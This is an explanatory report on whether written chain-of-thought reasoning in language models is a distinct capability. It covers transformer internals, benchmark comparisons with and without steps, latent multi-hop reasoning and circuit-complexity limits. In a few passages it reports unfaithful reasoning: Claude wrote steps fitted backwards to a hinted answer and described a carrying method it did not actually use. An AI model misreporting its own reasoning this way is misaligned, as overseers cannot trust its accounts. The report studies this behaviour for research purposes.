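# Whether explicit verbal or symbolic reasoning is a distinct capability in language models, and what that implies for neurosymbolic AI

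## What the question asks and what it takes to answer it

A language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and appending it. When asked a question, it can answer at once or first write out intermediate steps, in words or in symbols such as equations. These steps are called a chain of thought, and explicit reasoning is reasoning carried out through them. Models trained to write long chains of thought do far better on hard mathematics than their predecessors did, and researchers disagree about why. Some treat explicit reasoning as a capability distinct from whatever happens inside the model when it answers at once. Others regard the written steps as a partial report of computation done elsewhere in the model, or simply as a way to do more computation before answering.

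The disagreement matters for neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a program that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. A designer who adds such a program to a language model assumes that it can supply something the network lacks. Whether that is true depends on what the network is already doing when it writes out its reasoning steps.

### How a language model produces text

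Large language models are, with few exceptions, transformers, a type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for the purpose. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out how one works. The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Two components in each layer adjust the lists. The attention component gathers information from the current position and earlier ones in the text, and the feed-forward component then works on each position by itself. Both add their results to the list that is already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction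 in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the update at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a token at that layer. To give an idea of size, the model at the centre of *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers.

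After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token. The system appends the new token to the text and begins the next pass.

Attention at any layer can draw only on what the layer below produced, at the current position and earlier ones. A result that forms only near the top of the stack is therefore unavailable to the lower layers at every later position, unless the model writes it out as a token, which enters again at the bottom. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, find it strange that writing should help, since the model only translates its own hidden states into words and back, and gains no new knowledge. The network's layout partly explains how writing can help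 without adding information about the problem, because writing lets the full stack process a result that formed too late for most layers to use.

Suppose a language model is asked to compute 12 × 34. If it answers immediately, the first token after the equals sign must already belong to the answer, 408, so anything that does the job of 12 × 4 and 12 × 30 has to arise in the hidden states. An answer of several tokens takes several passes, but each of those passes must produce part of the answer. With a chain of thought in the format that *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) used as training text, the model first writes 48 (12 × 4), then 360 (12 × 30), and then their sum. By the time it reaches the sum, 48 and 360 are part of its input, just as 12 and 34 are, and it only has to add them.

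The benefit extends only to work that is written down. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that learned to split 983 × 43 into partial products. It correctly wrote that 900 × 40 is 36,000, was reliable on single-digit products, and could add two numbers almost without error. But the training format called for adding all the partial products at once, with no running total, and the model gave 43,992 instead of 42,269.

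### Where written steps came from

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (*Show Your Work*, 2021) trained models to write the steps of a calculation into what they called a scratchpad. They argued that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot do more computation on a harder problem before it answers. Models above a certain size learned to add numbers of up to eight digits with a scratchpad, while models trained to answer directly failed even at the largest size tested, one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which the training had not covered, direct answering failed completely and the scratchpad models improved with size.

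Within a couple of months, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models needed no special training for this. The researchers put worked examples, usually eight, before the question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The solution shows that two cans hold six balls, then adds five and six, and only then gives the answer. The model imitated the format and wrote its own steps. Scores improved only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote chains that Wei and colleagues judged "fluent but illogical", and scored lower than when they answered immediately.

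Reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, arrived in September 2024. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students. The company's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12%. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for training such models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's first model, R1-Zero, earned reward only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.

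That process did not reward the model for particular steps or for describing its own computation accurately, so the chain contains whatever tended to come before correct answers. Its faithfulness, the degree to which the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer, therefore has to be tested.

Models can also work through several steps without writing any of them. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit reasoning, in which the model generates textual steps and then an answer that depends on the question and those steps, from implicit reasoning, in which internal states replace the text. Implicit reasoning is also called latent reasoning, the term used from here on. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Claude was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located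 and answered Austin, and the researchers found that an internal representation of Texas was active as it did so. When they replaced this representation with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which shows that the answer depended on an intermediate step Claude never wrote down. Some newer models are designed to do most of their intermediate work this way.

### Four meanings of "distinct capability"

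People who say that explicit reasoning is a distinct capability may have any of four claims in mind:

- Written steps raise accuracy.
- Written steps allow computations that a single forward pass cannot do.
- The content of the written steps causes the answer.
- Written steps rest on machinery inside the model that an experimenter can impair or improve on its own.

**Accuracy** is the easiest to check, by comparing the same model's scores on the same problems with and without a chain of thought. But Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that this comparison simultaneously changes the text the model can consult, the amount of computation it performs before answering, and the path its hidden states take. Any of these changes could explain a higher score.

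The gap may also come from training, in which case it is weak evidence about what the network can compute. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, and it got fewer than 1% right. Enlarging the network to twelve layers did not help. They also studied a second two-layer model whose training text included the steps at first, with a few removed in each round of training until none were left. This model got 100% right while writing only the answer. Someone who had compared only the first model with one that writes out the steps would have wrongly concluded that writing them was necessary.

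Mathematics can settle part of the question of **what a single pass cannot do**. Theorists prove which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve, and experimenters look for the predicted failures by adding dependent steps to a problem one at a time. A failure by itself is weak evidence of such a limit. The study of tiny transformers attributes its model's wrong sums to six layers being too few to add as many as nine terms, but the two-layer multiplier of Bai and colleagues handles many partial products at once after different training. Its task is a little easier than it sounds, because the answer has eight digits and each digit gets its own pass. A proof shows what writing out steps makes possible, but not whether any trained model uses its steps that way. Extra tokens can also provide room for computation without meaning anything. Wei and colleagues had models write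 a row of dots before answering and saw roughly the baseline score, but Wang cites later work in which meaningless filler tokens kept much of the gain on some tasks.

To find out whether **the content causes the answer**, researchers edit a step, leave the rest alone and see whether the answer changes to match. Wang also requires that the amount of computation stay fixed, and that the same amount spent on tokens without the relevant content fail to produce the same effect. Few experiments meet that standard. Even a clean positive result would not show that the model needs the steps, since it may use them on a problem it could have solved in its hidden states. Steps that appear before an answer may also have been chosen to fit it. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard problem and a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, producing intermediate steps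 that would lead to the hinted result.

Supporting the claim about **separate machinery** requires a dissociation, which is evidence that one ability can fail or go unused while another works normally. The experimenter looks for parts of the network that matter for reasoning, switches them off or turns them up, and checks what else changes. This claim is more independent of the other three than it may seem. A model could gain a great deal from writing out steps, and depend on every one of them, while processing them with the same components it uses for any other text. Conversely, Wang describes experiments that raised reasoning accuracy by turning up a small number of internal features, with no chain of thought in the prompt. If that result generalizes, reasoning does have machinery that can be improved separately, but that machinery is not specific to writing out steps.

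Wang concludes that hidden states should be the default place to look for reasoning, with the written chain as a partial interface to them. This is a position paper, and Wang concedes that many of the interventions it relies on did not match the amount of computation across conditions, so the conclusion is better treated as a working hypothesis. Wang also makes an exception for systems that force the answer to pass through the written trace, for example by handing the trace to a solver that computes the result. In such systems, including many neurosymbolic ones, the trace is part of the reasoning by construction.

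### Verbal is one thing and symbolic another

The phrase "verbal or symbolic reasoning" covers two properties, and reasoning can have either one without the other. Reasoning is verbal if it is in a natural language such as English. It is symbolic if it applies explicit rules to discrete symbols based on their form, regardless of what they stand for. Long multiplication is symbolic in this sense because it applies the same rules to the digits whether they count apples or dollars.

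A chain of thought can be verbal without being symbolic. In one worked example from Wei and colleagues, the question is where Sammy might go to be where the people are. The reasoning given is that race tracks, deserts, apartments and roadblocks don't have a lot of people but populated areas do, so the answer is populated areas. That answer is sensible, but no rule leads from one sentence to the next, and the claim about race tracks is doubtful. The scratchpads of Nye and colleagues are symbolic and contain almost no English. For 29 + 57, the training text records the digit 6 and a carry of 1, then the digit 8 and a carry of 0.

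Hidden states also vary in how closely their computation resembles a textbook method. Bai and colleagues examined a model they had successfully trained to multiply. Its first layer forms products of pairs of digits and stores them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieves the products needed for each digit of the answer. These are the partial products of the schoolbook method, computed without writing out any steps. It is less certain whether the model follows a rule. It represents digits as points on a pentagonal prism, and it learned only four-digit problems, whereas a rule for multiplication should work at any length. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 looks less like the textbook method. Anthropic found that one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer,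 Claude instead described the standard method of carrying the 1.

How much the English itself contributes is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, to make the chains easier to read, performance dropped slightly, which counts against the idea that the reasoning depends on well-formed prose. But Wei and colleagues also had the model write only an equation before its answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, a collection of harder school word problems. They concluded that the GSM8K questions were too difficult to turn into an equation without working through them in words first. If they were right about the models of 2022, the words mainly helped the model translate the story into symbols. A program that executes rules can work from those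 symbols, but it cannot correct the model's mistakes in translating the story.

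## Measuring what a model can do with and without written steps

Researchers can measure the effect of written steps by comparing a model's answers to the same problems with and without them. Answers without steps are harder to get, because current models usually write out steps by default and some have no setting that turns this off.

### The paired comparison

The problems should have answers that a program can check, such as a number, a name or a choice among four options. The experimenter first collects the model's immediate answers, and sometimes an instruction is enough to get them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) tested a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The testers told Astra to begin its reply with the final answer and then stop, and they checked that it had produced no hidden reasoning tokens. After collecting the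 immediate answers, the experimenter gives the same model the same problems with room to write steps, compares the two answers to each problem, and repeats the comparison for each type of task.

Here is an invented example with 200 problems, half of them mathematics and half commonsense questions.

| Invented results | Right both times | Right only with steps | Right only without steps | Wrong both times |
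|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100) | 35 | 36 | 3 | 26 |
| Commonsense (100) | 65 | 4 | 7 | 24 |
| All (200) | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The model got 110 problems right immediately and 140 with steps, a gain of 15 percentage points. That gain comes entirely from the 50 problems whose result changed. If $b$ problems went from wrong to right, $c$ went from right to wrong and $n$ is the total, the gap and its standard error are

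$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{40-10}{200} = 0.15 \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{50-4.5}}{200} \approx 0.034$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 22 points. Someone who compared only the two totals, as if they came from different sets of problems, would get a wider interval, from about 6 to 24 points.

The overall gain of 15 points averages two different results. In mathematics, the model gained 33 points with steps, with an interval from about 23 to 43. On the commonsense questions, it did 3 points worse with steps, but the interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 3, so 100 questions are too few to tell whether steps help or hurt. Some of the changes may also be noise, since a model that samples its tokens can get a problem right once and wrong the next time. Experimenters limit this noise by always taking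 the most probable token or by running each problem several times.

### Where written steps help

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that chains of thought help mainly with symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. Much of the early evidence for them had come from mathematics, and many researchers expected the benefit to extend to any problem that calls for reasoning. For the first of two tests, Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chains of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. Written steps added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

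They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Written steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, the school word problems, and by up to 41.6 points on MATH, which has harder problems. Written steps made almost no difference on reading comprehension or on commonsense questions, such as where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day.

The same division appears within MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of subjects. As much as 95% of the gain from written steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. The equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, and because it may occur only in the response, it sorts questions partly by how the model handled them. But the survey of papers, which sorted tasks by subject, found much the same pattern.

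Written steps have a small benefit outside mathematics and logic. Sprague and colleagues tested the 14 models on 13 datasets of this kind, making 182 comparisons. About nine would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance if steps had no effect, so the researchers used a threshold of 0.027%. Fifty-nine comparisons passed this stricter threshold, 26 of them on MMLU or its harder successor, where the mathematical questions account for most of the gain. Steps also helped consistently on StrategyQA, a set of questions designed to be broken into parts, where ten of the models improved.

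To see what the steps contribute, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The model first wrote a plan, either a Python program for a word problem or a set of logical formulas for a logic puzzle. In one condition it then answered immediately, and in another it worked through the plan step by step. In a third, a Python interpreter or a logic solver executed the plan. On many of the datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one, especially in mathematics. Using the interpreter or solver improved results further in most settings. The researchers concluded that chains of thought are a poor but universal substitute for such programs. The programs still depended on the language model to turn the question into a plan.

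Written steps can also lower scores, as Wei and colleagues found with small models. Sprague and colleagues mention losses on some non-symbolic tasks but did not investigate what those tasks have in common. They tested models that were prompted to write steps, before reinforcement learning had produced the long chains of today's reasoning models.

### How immediate answers have improved

The value of written steps depends on what the model can do without them, and that has changed quickly. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, tracked the change with a scale that the evaluation group METR had devised for longer tasks. Each problem gets an estimate $t$ of how long a person would need to solve it, and a curve relates that time to the model's chance of success:

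$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

$\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. $h$ is the 50% time horizon, meaning that the model gets half the problems right when they take a human that long. Greenblatt found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 when it answered easy mathematics problems immediately. The horizon had been doubling every nine months.

No one timed people on these problems. Instead, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, this time with written steps, to estimate how long the median AIME participant would need for each, and considered the estimates roughly reasonable but worse than real timings. If every estimate is too long by the same factor, the horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time is unaffected. If the error grows with difficulty, the doubling time is wrong too. The estimates also depend on the reference group, because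 AIME participants are strong students and most people would take longer.

At that pace, a model released in September 2026 would have had a horizon of about seven minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that contamination (test problems in the training data) may have inflated Astra's figure.

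*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes, from 37 benchmarks that also cover puzzles, science and programming. The estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left the fitted curve too flat to locate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On the tasks with one-token answers, the fit gave two and a half hours. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. It is reasonable to assume that no model solves a 96-hour task in one pass, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary, and with only one of them the estimate exceeds an hour. The task length at which Astra gets four problems in five right changes less, from about a minute without the imaginary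 tasks to a minute and a half with them.

The gains without written steps were much larger on some benchmarks than on others. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 39% of the competition mathematics problems this way, and Astra solved 77%. On a task that requires a chain of lookups, the score rose from 63% to 100%. Scores rose only from 25% to 31% on Sudoku, and from 3% to 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle in which the digits must also satisfy sums and products.

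OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports the model's best score with any amount of reasoning on three of the benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and the ARC-AGI puzzles involve finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.5, immediate | Astra, immediate | Astra, best with any amount of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
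| GPQA Diamond | 64 | 89 | 96.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28 | 92 | 98.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 55 | 95.0 |

The 40-point difference on ARC-AGI-2 is only a rough indication of what written steps add, because the prompts differ and the immediate versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles require a one-token answer, while the usual versions require a whole grid. The rise from 1% to 55% is more reliable because both models took the same test, although the testers gave Astra a different instruction.

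### Chaining remembered facts

It is hard to say how many steps a competition problem contains, but the number is clear in questions that chain facts. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, so researchers call this a two-hop question.

A correct answer does not prove that the model made both hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name often appeared near "United States" in the training text, a model could produce that correct answer without identifying the year. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in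 the training text.

Researchers can also rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models that learned invented facts in additional training and then had to combine two facts without written steps. They failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was one they had learned earlier. These successes are good evidence of latent reasoning, because no training text contained the combination. Failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret, since facts learned late in training may be stored differently from facts seen many times before.

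Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* returns to real facts, combined in ways unlikely to have appeared in print. The questions were also chosen so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. A three-hop question might be "What is the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4 and 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Filler tokens raised the Gemini and Opus 4 scores; without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%.

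Gemini's scores are less certain because Google provides no way to switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of Gemini's reply so that an answer would come next, and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned but the service relaying its replies omitted the reasoning.

In the same tests, one additional hop could make a question much harder for Opus 4.5. The model was right in all 128 attempts when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). It was wrong in all 128 when asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which also requires using the sum, 82, to look up lead. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 followed two and three links perfectly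 and four links more than 75% of the time. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in using one remembered fact to retrieve the next.

### What can distort the gap

Memorised answers raise the immediate score and make written steps look less useful than they are. Other distortions make the steps look more useful than they are. A model trained largely on long chains of thought may do badly at immediate answers simply because the format is unfamiliar. On sums of two remembered facts, Opus 4.5 got 64.7% right when the question appeared once, with no examples, and 84.7% when it appeared five times. Greenblatt found that worked examples had a similar effect. Testing only the plain prompt would have overestimated what steps add by about 20 points. Training made an even larger difference in Bai and colleagues' work on transformers that multiply.

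A model can also write intermediate steps within the answer itself. When it must reply with a program, it can work out the later lines from the earlier ones, whereas a single-number reply leaves no room for steps. Six of the 37 benchmarks in the Astra test call for long replies such as programs. Including them raises the estimated horizon from about 19 to 25 minutes, though other differences between the tasks could be responsible. For short answers, researchers can check for steps by recording where in the output the answer appears. Sprague and colleagues did this to make sure that their direct answers came early.

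Each token of the chain also adds computation. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same computational budget, for instance by combining direct answers to several versions of the prompt. Because the studies they surveyed generally did not do this, Sprague and colleagues dismiss the average gain of 0.7 points on non-symbolic tasks. Even with equal budgets, the methods differ because each written step can build on the one before, while direct answers generated in parallel cannot use each other's results.

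### Whether the two abilities respond to different training

If immediate answers and written reasoning improved under different kinds of training, that would be some reason to regard them as separate abilities. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves with some changes to the architecture, and when the base model, the network before any fine-tuning, predicts the next token with less error, usually measured as perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong contributor draganover (2026) collected further evidence that base models with lower perplexity later do better without written steps.

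Reinforcement learning most visibly affects written reasoning, but the rise in R1-Zero's AIME score doesn't show whether the training also improved the model's immediate answers.

OpenAI's recent models offer a partial comparison. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the best scores with reasoning rose by 2.5 points or less on GPQA Diamond and the two ARC-AGI benchmarks in the table, while the AI Security Institute's horizon for immediate answers grew more than eightfold. But Sol already scored above 92% on all three benchmarks, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI reports a larger rise, from 83.0% to 97.6%, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, so written reasoning was improving too.

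Immediate answers do not improve uniformly either. Opus 4 was better than its successor, Opus 4.5, at chaining remembered facts, so the changes between those models did not raise a single general capacity for reasoning without written steps.

A cleaner experiment would measure one base model's answers with and without written steps, before and after reinforcement learning. It would then apply the same reinforcement learning to several base models that differ in perplexity. Comparisons between commercial models cannot replace this experiment, because developers change many things at once. draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends the text through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the report is correct, each forward pass performs more sequential steps than Astra's layer count suggests, and some of the improvement in its immediate answers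 may come from that extra depth rather than from training.

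## Working out which problems need written steps

If Astra does loop its layers, the loops help by adding serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. Written steps also add serial depth. A model with 32 layers can do only 32 successive rounds of computation to produce each token. A longer prompt does not add rounds, because each layer processes all the positions in the text at once. But an answer that follows 100 written tokens can depend on 101 successive passes through the layers, or 3,232 rounds.

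Some problems look sequential but need very little of this depth. A person averages a thousand numbers by adding them one at a time, but a single attention step can average them all at once. Theorists look for problems that allow no such shortcut to find out what a single pass cannot do. A standard candidate amounts to tracking five cups as they are shuffled.

### Following five cups

Cups A to E start in positions 1 to 5, and someone makes six swaps.

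| Swap | Positions exchanged | Cups in positions 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | E C B A D |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | A C B E D |

The instructions name positions, so the effect of a swap on a particular cup depends on the swaps before it. Cup A moves to position 3, then to position 4, and then back to position 1. The order of the swaps also matters, since swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 4 moves cup A to position 4, while the reverse order moves it to position 3.

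A model that writes out the right-hand column only has to copy the previous line, find the next swap in the list and exchange two letters each time. A list of six thousand swaps would need more lines, but each line would be no harder to write.

A model that must answer immediately could apply the swaps one at a time in successive layers, but a long list would need more layers than the model has. It can use fewer layers by merging swaps before applying them to the cups. The first two swaps combine into 35142, which means that position 1 is filled from position 3, position 2 from position 5, and so on. The next two combine into 21435 and the last two into 42513, and a network can work out all three at the same time. Merging the first two results gives 53412, and merging that with the third gives 13254, or A C B E D. The calculation takes three rounds instead of six.

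*Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses this method on a closely related puzzle, in which five lines change rows at each stage of a drawing. Merging two rearrangements takes only a lookup in a table of fixed size, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. Because the number of layers is fixed, this method also fails on a long enough list.

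With two cups, there is a method that handles any number of swaps without needing more layers. The order of the swaps doesn't matter, and the cups end up exchanged exactly when the number of swaps is odd, so the model only has to count. With three or four cups, the order matters, but the problem can still be split into a fixed number of stages that each require only counting. Mathematicians call groups of rearrangements that allow this solvable. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that solvable groups have constant-depth shortcuts. Five is the smallest number of objects whose rearrangements do not form a solvable group.

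### Constant depth and growing depth

The lack of this particular shortcut does not prove that there is no other. To investigate further, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Two classes of problem matter here:

- $TC^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant however long the input is. A gate may take any number of inputs, and besides AND, OR and NOT there is a majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.
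- $NC^1$ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

In both classes the number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Every problem in $TC^0$ is also in $NC^1$.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in $TC^0$. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof. The proof builds a small circuit for each part of a layer, using majority gates to compute attention's averages over the text, and then connects the circuits of successive layers. The finished circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is constant.

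A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that following the five cups is $NC^1$-complete, which means a constant-depth circuit for this problem would yield constant-depth circuits for every problem in $NC^1$. Therefore, if $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ are different classes, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the five cups through lists of every length. Better training would not help, since the result covers every setting of the parameters.

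The result also depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Researchers usually assume that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to represent a position in the text. Unlimited precision could make a transformer much more powerful, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is widely considered unrealistic. With a constant number of bits, a transformer falls into an even smaller class, whose circuits have no majority gates and cannot compute a majority.

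No proof that $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, from November, still calls the separation a standard conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August that it was open even whether $TC^0$ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Separating $TC^0$ from $NC^1$ would have settled that question. AI models have since proved several famous results in complexity theory, but none of these separates the two classes. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

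Most theorists expect $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ to be different, but they have had a reason for caution since October, when OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers had used this hypothesis to derive many other claims about which problems are hard. The argument about the cups would fail in the same way if $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ turned out to be equal.

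There is also a limit that relies on no conjecture. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer with $L$ layers cannot carry out a chain of $L$ dependent function applications whenever

$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads (units that gather information in parallel within a layer), $d$ is the size of each head, $p$ is the number of bits of precision and $n$ is the length of the prompt. The exponent makes this limit remote from practice. For a tiny two-layer model in which $H \times d \times p$ is only 100, the prompt would need at least $100^{256}$ tokens, a number with 513 digits. The theorem confirms that depth limits exist without giving one that any real model could reach.

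### How much a given number of written steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared written steps with the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Let $t(n)$ be the number of written steps a transformer may take on an input of length $n$. Their main result is

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

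The left side means that a transformer can solve any problem a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, by writing one token for each step. The right side means that the transformer can solve only problems a Turing machine could solve in about $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

To prove the left side, they used the chain of thought as a log of the Turing machine's steps. A Turing machine moves a head along a tape, reading and overwriting symbols, but a language model can only append to its text. Each token therefore records what the machine wrote and which way the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

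A handful of written steps adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows why when the number of steps is constant: a circuit can test every possible chain at once and keep the one the transformer would have written. The same idea works when the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, there are 1,024 possible chains of 10 tokens, few enough for a circuit to give each its own branch, but the number of possible chains of 1,000 tokens has 302 digits. Merrill and Sabharwal had not ruled out that a logarithmic number of steps might add a little power, although they knew of no problem where it would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a logarithmic number of steps stay within $TC^0$.

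If the conjecture holds, writing a linear number of steps, one for each item in the input, clearly extends what a transformer can do. It can then imitate any finite automaton, a device that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. An automaton that tracks the cups needs 120 states, one for each possible order, so a transformer can track them by writing the current order after each swap. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, though running a large model for that many steps may be impractical.

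These positive results assume somewhat idealised transformers, in which attention averages exactly over the best-matching positions and ignores the others, and the network can normalise selected parts of a hidden state separately. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits hold with or without the changes to the architecture, so they apply more directly to real models. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if the chain's length is unbounded.

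### Depth without writing

Adding layers is another way to increase serial depth. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length. This is enough to imitate any finite automaton, including the one for the cups, and to solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. In their experiments on automata, the depth needed for successful training closely matched the depth that the theory requires.

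| Problem | Constant number of layers | Layers grow with log *n* | Written steps known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cups, *n* swaps | Yes | Yes | None |
| Five cups, *n* swaps | No, if $TC^0 \neq NC^1$ | Yes | About *n* |
| Is there a path between two points? | No, under a similar conjecture | Yes | About *n*² |
| Does a conclusion follow from a set of simple if-then rules? | No, under a similar conjecture | No, under a similar conjecture | Polynomial in *n* |

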